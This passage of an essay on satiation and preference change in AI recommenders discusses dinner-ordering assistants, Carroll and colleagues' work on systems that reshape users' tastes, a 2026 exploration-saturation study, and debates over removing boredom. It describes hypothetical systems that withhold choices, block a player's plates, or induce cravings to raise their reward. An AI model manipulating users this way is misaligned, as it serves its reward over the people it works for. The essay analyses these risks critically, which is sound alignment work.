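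Here a narrow view of tonight conflicts with a broader view of the week. Following the broader view makes her better off, and she can understand why, so the assistant has a good case for suggesting salad. It has a weaker case for refusing to order pizza, because she may have a guest or know something else about tonight that the model leaves out, and overruling the plan once does her little harm.

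Withholding is more worrying when the system's reward ignores the time she spends waiting. If the assistant maximizes the average rating of the meals it delivers, it will score higher with one pizza a week, which she rates 2.97, than with the best daily menu, which averages 1.45. Yet the daily menu gives her about 10 units of enjoyment over a week, more than three times as much as the single pizza. A longer wait would raise the rating further. If abstaining also made her crave pizza, the rating could exceed 3, and a reward that counted her relief but not her discomfort would give the system a reason to cause the craving.

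A system can also withhold something until the person stops wanting it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping someone in a cooking game. The player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups on plates, but each time he puts an onion in a pot, he likes onions more. Since every soup needs three onions, a player who likes onions can get more enjoyment. A robot that maximizes real-time reward can therefore get more reward by blocking the plates until he gives in and starts putting onions in the pot.

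The robot and the dinner assistant both withhold something now to increase enjoyment later, but the robot changes the player's taste by blocking plates, while a break from pizza restores the taste the woman already had. These effects can be hard to tell apart from behaviour, because in both cases the person stops asking for the thing. If the woman is pleased when the assistant offers pizza again after a break, the assistant has probably only let her satiation fade.

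### Serving novelty until it tires the user

Satiation gives a recommender a reason to offer variety, but people can tire of unfamiliar things too. Someone who has had a new dish every evening for a month may want an ordinary pizza.

Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, looked for the level of exploration at which a further increase no longer raises a user's expected utility. They tested four recommenders on each of two public datasets: MovieLens-1M, with about 1 million film ratings from 6,040 users, and Last.fm, with about 19 million records of music listening from 1,000 users. The recommenders ranged from a list of the most popular items to a neural network and a method that follows links between users and items.

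They measured exploration mainly by how evenly the recommendations were spread across kinds of content. As a stand-in for utility, they used how often the recommendations included the item a user chose next. They also list whether the user continued the session as a measure. They then sorted the recommendations from least to most exploratory and compared utility between neighbouring groups.

On Last.fm, utility fell steadily as exploration increased for BPR-MF, a standard method that infers tastes from patterns in past choices. Utility fluctuated widely for the most-popular list and stayed near zero for the link-based method. For the neural network, it rose at first and then levelled off unevenly. On MovieLens, the curves were flatter and the gains soon ran out. Users with short histories tended to reach the saturation point earlier, so Ayiku and colleagues recommend adjusting the amount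 of exploration for each person.

Giving people control over novelty seems sensible, but the study is weak evidence that novelty tires them. It used existing logs, so the users never saw the recommendations it evaluated. A more varied list may just be less likely to contain the next song someone was already going to play. The experiment also did not vary the amount of exploration separately from the recommender that produced the list.

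Another problem is that the definition counts a flat line as saturation. If a recommender almost never predicts a user's next choice, utility stays near zero at every level of exploration, and the user appears saturated from the start. This is especially likely for people with short histories, because the recommender has less to learn from and fewer chances to predict correctly. Some of the difference between users may therefore reflect poor predictions or noise.

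The study also doesn't measure satiation as a temporary fall in enjoyment. To do that, researchers would have to give the same people many unfamiliar items in a row, then some familiar ones, and see whether they wanted novelty again. If they did, the assistant could treat unfamiliarity as an attribute with its own satiation level, like cheese or tomato, and offer her an old favourite as a rest from it.

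A designer can make the problem worse by having the system plan only one step ahead. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait earns more engagement immediately but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system with a longer horizon can account for that loss of trust, and they report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to benefit from changing its users, as it did with Bob. They prove that, under fairly broad conditions, real-time reward will favour an irreversible change over a long enough horizon if the changed person can yield a higher average reward.

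### Removing the capacity for boredom

A sufficiently powerful system could remove the woman's satiation instead of managing it. If pizza never lost its appeal, she could eat it every day with an enjoyment of 3 each time, about twice the average of her best menu now. Anyone who cares only about enjoyment at the time should welcome the change. Stigler and Becker's approach would not rule it out either, since the designer could include her tendency to satiate in the state and treat its removal as an investment.

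Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against such a change in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), where he ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the qualities that make the future worth having. He sees no need for people to tire of breathing, which supports everything else, or of thinking, which takes endlessly different forms. He wants novelty in the activities between these two, where a person can still learn something. Replaying one level of a video game forever would not provide that novelty, even if the colours changed slightly each time.

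Any intelligent agent has to explore to find out what works, but Yudkowsky argues that efficient exploration looks quite different from the human pursuit of novelty. A machine that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would search hard for better methods at first. As the search produced fewer improvements, it would spend more of its resources on the best method so far and repeat it indefinitely. Evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but they now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex even when they use birth control.

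The paperclip argument is convincing about exploration. A dinner assistant that treated rewards as fixed would likewise stop trying new dishes once it was sure that pizza was best. If the world kept changing, an efficient agent would have to keep checking for better options, but only as often as it was likely to find one. So if people value novelty for itself, a system built only to explore efficiently would not preserve it, though this doesn't establish that they are right to value it.

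Several early commenters on the essay doubted that people value novelty in this way. One pointed out that many people are happy to succeed the same way year after year, and that they seek new cars or partners for status. Another cited people who enjoy playing *Mario Kart* thousands of times. A third described boredom as a signal that the current activity isn't serving a person's other goals. If this is all boredom does, a system that served those goals well would make it unnecessary.

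Other commenters raised the case of strawberries, which people enjoy again after a pause. One suggested assigning value to a whole sequence, such as strawberries on Tuesday and blueberries on Wednesday, rather than to eating strawberries. This fits satiation well, but it also distinguishes satiation from the novelty Yudkowsky defends. The woman can return to pizza forever without learning anything from it, so a system could give her as much variety as her appetite requires without bringing anything new into her life.

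*Utopic Nightmares*, a later essay, treats boredom as a defect that people might eventually remove. It grants that boredom once helped drive scientific progress, but imagines a future in which further progress adds little to human happiness. People could then edit boredom out or control when they feel it. The essay compares this to the way we already manage our emotions by avoiding people who make us angry. It answers the worry that such control would make life less exciting by saying that people could change that reaction too.

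That last reply would justify too much, because converted Bob is also content with his conversion, and a system that may edit every objection can obtain approval for anything. But people's horror beforehand doesn't settle the question either. The essay points out that the present might horrify someone from the past, and according to a *Book Review* of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss permanent bliss by reflex. Some commenters on *Utopic Nightmares* still found the proposal repugnant. One said that he would rather die than live in a happiness cut off from reality, and argued that the edit would be pointless anyway because mathematics alone offers endless new problems.

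The disagreement is about what kind of person to be. A reward function for meals cannot represent the woman's wish, if she has one, to remain someone who tires of things. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their formal setting, where a person can value the results of a change but cannot directly state a preference about moving from one reward function to another.

### Asking, planning and limiting influence

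The simplest remedy is to ask the woman what she wants. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a good assistant admits when it is unsure what a person wants and leaves hard choices to them, while helping them make an informed decision. It also respects the values behind an immediate request and lets those values develop without manipulating them. Here, the assistant could describe two possible weeks and let her choose one, with the option to change any dinner on the day.

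Her answer will depend on when the assistant asks. If she has just eaten pizza, projection bias may lead her to ask for too little of it later. For temporary states like this, the assistant can ask on several different evenings and look for a menu she approves on most of them. For a lasting change, it has to ask beforehand, because her approval afterward may result from the change itself. Even then, her earlier answer shouldn't always bind her. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. Obeying the first request protects Alice from temptation but also prevents her from changing her mind. She could lessen this problem by deciding in advance how she may cancel the rule, perhaps after a day's delay.

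Planning over whole sequences works well for satiation, but it requires a good model. A system that can plan for her appetite to recover can also plan to reshape her tastes. A designer could reduce this risk by limiting the system to planning tonight's dinner. She loses little from this limit in the running example, but would lose more if her satiation were mild. A short horizon also doesn't prevent influence that increases reward immediately, such as clickbait.

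Limits on influence address the risk more directly, but they need a baseline. Constrained real-time reward requires the system to leave a person's reward functions as they would have been without it. If satiation counted as a change of reward function, this requirement would be far too strict. Every dinner affects what the woman wants next, so the assistant could do little except copy the orders she would have placed herself. ParetoUD would allow changes that all her selves accept, but if each self judged all the pizzas by its appetite that night, hardly any menu would qualify. The baseline is also unclear, because inaction by a dinner service could mean sending nothing, repeating her last order or leaving her to cook.

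A workable limit would allow changes that fade after a pause and restrict those that last. The assistant could then let her tire of pizza and recover, but it could not accustom her to expensive restaurants or dull her sense of boredom unless she consented first. This would prevent some beneficial influence, since people also learn to like bitter greens and difficult music, and it depends on being able to tell the two kinds of change apart. The designer might also have reasons to set the limit loosely. Carroll and colleagues note that companies' economic incentives often conflict with their users' well-being, and a designer paid by a restaurant for every order would gain from a customer who never tired of its pizza.
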